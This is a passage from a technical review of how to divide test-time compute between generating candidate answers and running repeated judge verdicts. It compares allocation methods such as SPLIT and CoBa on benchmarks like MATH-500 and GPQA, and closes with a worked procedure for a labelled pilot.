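The agreement in step 3 determines how much a majority vote can help. SPLIT assumes that acceptance propensities follow a beta distribution, whose mean is the acceptance rate and whose spread depends on a number κ. Among wrong candidates, the correlation between two verdicts on the same candidate is then 1/(κ + 1). Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong candidates. A majority of three verdicts accepts 21.6% of them if the verdicts are independent (very large κ), 25.5% if κ is 4, and 30% if κ is 0, when all verdicts on a candidate are the same.

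For language-model judges, SPLIT is most accurate when it averages the formula over the pilot problems, using each problem's own candidates and verdicts instead of fitted distributions. The forecasts that came close to the measured gain on GPQA used the same method.

### How close the plans come to the best

Iyengar measures a plan by its regret, which is how many percentage points it falls short of the best plan in hindsight. If the best plan solves 60% of problems and the chosen one solves 59.5%, the regret is 0.5 points.

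The test with real judges used the pool of eight language models from the Weaver data. SPLIT chose among one, three, five and nine verdicts per candidate, using half of the problems as its pilot, and Iyengar scored the choice on the other half. Each verdict counted as one candidate's worth of compute. These are the average regrets over budgets from 16 to 1,024 units:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
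|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent verdicts | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always one verdict | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine verdicts | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Adapted Singhi rule | 0.05 | 1.20 |

The adapted Singhi rule is based on the Llama exponents and starts from one verdict per candidate at the smallest budget. On MATH-500, this rule and a single verdict per candidate both do as well as SPLIT, so a pilot would have gained almost nothing. On GPQA, both extremes lose, because one verdict per candidate lets too many wrong answers through and nine leave too few candidates when the budget is small.

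Some of the larger regrets in the study are weaker evidence against the rules than they seem. On MATH problems with a simulated judge, always using the strongest generator, Llama-3-70B, had a regret of 12.4 points, against 0.5 for SPLIT. But a candidate from Llama-3-70B uses about eight times as much of the budget as one from the 8-billion-parameter version. The smallest budgets don't cover even one candidate from the larger model, so the rule submits nothing, whereas most users would switch to the smaller model. On programming problems with real tests as the judge, the same rule had a regret of 0.94 points against 0.62 for SPLIT, a difference that could easily be chance.

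The best rule also depends on token prices. Always using the strongest generator is best on those programming problems if a token costs the same from every model, but not if the price grows in proportion to the number of parameters. SPLIT's regret stayed between 0.45 and 0.62 points under all five pricing schemes Iyengar tried.

SPLIT chooses well even when its forecasts are poor, because only the order of the plans matters. Let e be a plan's predicted success minus its actual success. The chosen plan has the highest prediction, so its regret can't exceed

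e(chosen plan) − e(best plan).

If SPLIT predicts 70% and 68% for two plans that solve 60% and 61% of problems, it overestimates them by 10 and 7 points, but choosing the first loses only one point. On the MATH problems, the largest forecast error among the plans averaged 11 points, so the predicted success rate is not a reliable forecast of how the system will perform. Low regret is not guaranteed either. For a test with 70 pilot problems and 13 plans, Iyengar's general bound allows 60 points for sampling error, which makes it too loose to be useful.

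This single preprint relies on older generators, mostly Llama 3 and Gemma models. The test with real judges also used large pilots, made up of half of the problems (250 from MATH-500 and 323 from GPQA), with 32 candidates per problem and eight stored verdicts per candidate. A pilot has to resemble the later work. When Iyengar used the oldest of 175 software agents as a small pilot, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

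### A filter that rejects the only attempt

Iyengar measured how much a judge can lower success when there is only one candidate, using stored work by a 32-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench Verified. A language model estimated the probability that each proposed repair was correct. A single attempt solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only repairs with an estimate of at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected about 23% of the correct repairs.

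SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for submitting an attempt at random. A simpler method, submitting the repair with the highest estimate, did better than any of the three thresholds tested, by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with 16. But it always submits a repair, even when there is only one attempt, so a filter makes more sense where a wrong repair does more harm than no repair.

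### Mixing generators

A second generator is useful only if it solves problems that the first one doesn't. Suppose generator A solves half of the problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the others. With eight attempts, its coverage is 49.8%. Four of those attempts are then replaced with attempts from generator B, which succeeds 20% of the time on average. If B solves the same half as A, with probability 0.4 per attempt, coverage falls slightly to 49.6%. If B solves the other half with the same probability, coverage rises to 90.4%. B's average success rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict whether the mix will help.

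Real generators are closer to the first case. On 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, and on the same 38 problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two would have added about 5 points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6. SPLIT, which estimates the correlation from the pilot, predicted 2.4. Software agents also share failures. All 175 agents failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

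### Stopping once a candidate passes

Giving every problem the same amount of compute uses more than necessary on easy ones. A system that picks at random among accepted candidates would do just as well to stop at the first accepted candidate and submit it. In the earlier example with a precision ceiling of 0.66, it would then need 2.4 candidates on average instead of 16.

Iyengar simulated this on programming problems from CodeContests, using success and acceptance rates measured on real programs. Each problem's public tests served as the judge. The first three rows and the last row show the percentage of problems solved.

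| Budget per problem | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2.9 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| Stop at first acceptance | 2.8 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 15.2 |
| Stop, and give savings to unsolved problems | 3.0 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 16.0 |
| Share of budget used without reallocation | 95% | 93% | 85% | 75% |
| Best fixed plan in hindsight | 3.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 16.5 |

Stopping saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss. The savings are modest because most of these problems never produce an accepted program and so use their full budget. Spending the saved budget on unsolved problems added about 0.4 points on average. A more elaborate version also updates its estimate of each problem's difficulty after every rejection and uses it to choose the next problem and generator. This version added 0.56 points over the fixed plan, but its advantage over simple stopping was not statistically significant.

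Early stopping works well with these public tests because they rarely accept wrong programs. But if only one candidate in 100 is correct and the judge accepts 20% of wrong ones, the search stops after about five candidates on average, almost always on a wrong one. The saved compute would then go to other problems even though this one is still unsolved. Early stopping also doesn't suit best-of-N, where a later candidate could get a higher score.

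### Deciding between another candidate and another verdict

A system can choose after each step whether to generate, judge or submit, instead of just deciding when to stop. FlexiVe chooses only between short and long runs of the judge. *BOSS* (2026) addresses a strict token limit per problem, where the system has to decide when to stop generating and use the remaining tokens to judge its answers. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) considers a panel, where the system chooses between general judges, specialists and stopping. It counts an automatic check as a tenth of a judge call.

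Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBa*, tested fixed rules for the whole process. Their system generates two candidates, and a small judge (Qwen3-8B) scores both. The system stops if at least 60% of the candidates share an answer and the judge's score is at least 0.7. With only two candidates, both must agree. Otherwise, the system adds candidates one at a time, up to eight, and checks the rule again after each. If eight candidates still don't meet the rule, a larger judge (Qwen3-14B) scores the four best. The final choice combines the frequency of each answer with the scores from both judges, giving the most weight to the larger judge's score.

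The tests used three generators with 8 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of logic and symbolic puzzles. All methods drew on the same 16 stored candidates per problem. The last column shows compute, calculated as each model's input and output tokens multiplied by its number of parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls | Compute relative to full CoBa |
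|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 75.7% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| CoBa, up to four candidates | 82.9% | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| Early stopping, "overthinking" rule | 83.5% | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| Self-consistency, 8 candidates | 84.5% | 8.0 | 1.22 |
| CoBa, up to eight candidates | 85.1% | 7.9 | 1.00 |
| Self-consistency, 16 candidates | 85.1% | 16.0 | 2.43 |
| Vote weighted by the model's own evaluations | 85.2% | 19.9 | 1.96 |

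The main comparison is with self-consistency over 16 candidates, which used 2.4 times as much compute to reach the same average accuracy. This average gives the 30 problems of one AIME contest as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500. When every problem counted equally, self-consistency was 0.7 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.25.

Compared with eight candidates, the saving was only 18%, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. The smaller version of CoBa also did slightly worse than the early-stopping rule, which used less compute and apparently no judge. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping when the answers agree, with the judges adding a little at higher budgets. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to replace their fixed decision rules, but on new datasets it nearly always submitted the first candidate.

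The choice can extend to how the generator works on a problem. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model choose a search method and a set of reasoning tools for each problem, while a discriminative verifier scored each step. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% with one ordinary attempt to 65.4% with ten rounds per problem, so the gain includes the effect of much more compute. The gains were weaker on the hardest problems, where Bilal and colleagues found the step scores less reliable.

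### Choosing how thoroughly to check

Some systems have only one candidate per problem and decide how carefully to check it. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, studied questions about company reports, which often require a calculation from a table. Their system chooses one of three levels of checking:

- It submits the answer unchecked.
- A model looks for obvious slips, such as a value from the wrong year, and corrects them.
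- A model solves the question without seeing the answer, a calculator carries out the arithmetic, and the system compares the two results.

A small classifier chooses among three levels for each question, using features such as the size of the table, the type of calculation and the generator's stated confidence. To train it, Jenq and Shen ran all three levels on 6,251 labelled questions and labelled each question with the level that had the best result after a penalty for tokens. They trained a separate classifier for each of 26 penalty sizes.

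With six models from the GPT-5.4 and Qwen families, the classifiers generally beat the light check applied to every question. They approached the accuracy of the full check with fewer tokens and sometimes exceeded it, perhaps partly because a check can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Jenq and Shen present these results as curves and give no accuracy figures. The curves also favour the method because they keep only the combinations of penalty and classifier that did best on the test questions. The study shows how to allocate tokens for checking, but it doesn't compare checking with a vote among several answers, so it doesn't show whether checking is the better use of those tokens.

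Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, divide one verification budget among many answers, each of which has to pass several kinds of check. The system estimates how much it would cost to certify each answer and works on the cheapest first. It certifies an answer once it is confident that every check would accept it more than half of the time. If a check has accepted an answer in a share m of n runs, the system's lower estimate of the true share is

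m − √((2/n) · ln(4Dn²/δ)),

where D is the number of answers times the number of checks, and δ is the allowed probability of any mistaken certification.

The test used one answer to each of 100 grade-school problems and three checks: whether the solution contains a readable final answer, whether one new solution reaches the same answer, and whether the majority of five new solutions does. The method certified more answers than either an even split of the budget or a similar method that ignored how much of the budget each check uses.

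However, the guarantee requires a great many runs. With D = 300 and δ = 0.02, the value in the paper's simulations, the formula requires at least 171 runs of each check, even if every run accepts the answer. Even the first check, which gives the same result every time, needs this many. Xue and colleagues could use so many runs because they drew them from stored results. The certificate also means only that most runs accept the answer, which a majority vote over unlimited verdicts would establish too. The order of work is more useful, since a system can start with the checks that take little compute without requiring this level of proof.

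### A procedure for 100 labelled problems

Suppose a user has a generator, a judge and 100 problems with known answers, and can use as much compute on each new problem as it takes to generate 48 candidates. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Measure the cost of a verdict.** Candidates average 6,000 tokens and verdicts 3,000, so the cost ratio λ is 0.5. A plan with N candidates and k verdicts each costs N(1 + 0.5k), which must not exceed 48. The options include 48 candidates without a judge, 32 with one verdict each, 19 with three, 13 with five and eight with nine.

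2. **Check whether verdicts vary.** The user runs the judge twice on eight candidates per problem. If the two verdicts differ on only 2% of candidates, repeated verdicts can change very little, and a better prompt or a different judge is a more promising use of time. Here they differ on 15%, and the wrong verdicts are mostly in the minority, so the user continues.

3. **Collect the full pilot.** The user generates 48 candidates per problem and collects nine verdicts on 32 of them. This costs 100 × (48 + 144) = 19,200 units, as much as solving 400 new problems. With only a few hundred problems to solve, it would be better to skip this step and use self-consistency, or a vote weighted by one verdict per candidate.

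4. **Replay every plan.** For the plan with 19 candidates and three verdicts, a program draws 19 of the judged candidates and three stored verdicts on each, then applies the selection rule that the finished system will use. It repeats this many times for each problem and averages the results. This needs no fitted distributions. The comparison should also include one longer attempt and one attempt by a stronger model, at the same cost.

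5. **Compare plans problem by problem.** The replays give these results:

| Candidates | Verdicts each | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 48 | 61 |
| 32 | 1 | 48 | 64 |
| 19 | 3 | 47.5 | 68 |
| 13 | 5 | 45.5 | 67 |
| 8 | 9 | 44 | 62 |

The plan with three verdicts solves seven more problems than self-consistency. Suppose it gains 12 problems relative to self-consistency and loses five. *Think Again or Think Longer?* counts such helpful and harmful changes separately when a system checks its answers. If two equally good plans differ on 17 problems, the difference in their totals has a standard deviation of about √17, or 4.1, so a lead of seven is encouraging but not conclusive. The one-problem lead over the plan with five verdicts is negligible. A pilot of this size can rule out poor plans but can't rank good ones, so the plan with three verdicts and the plan with five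 are both reasonable choices. The winner's score of 68 is probably also a little too high, because it is the best of several noisy results.

6. **Add stopping rules.** The user chooses 19 candidates with three verdicts and ranks them by their share of yes verdicts. A candidate with two no verdicts can reach a share of at most one third, so it needs no third verdict if another candidate already has two yes verdicts. The system can also stop early when the first few candidates agree and the judge accepts them. The stored data show how often each rule would change the answer and how much it would save.

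7. **Decide what happens when the judge rejects everything.** If a wrong answer is no worse than none, the system should submit the most common answer. If a wrong answer does harm, it should decline, and the user should compare the plans again with a penalty for wrong answers.

8. **Measure again after a change.** A new generator, a new prompt or harder problems can change which plan is best. After any of these changes, the user should label a fresh sample and repeat the comparison, at least for the current plan and its closest rivals.
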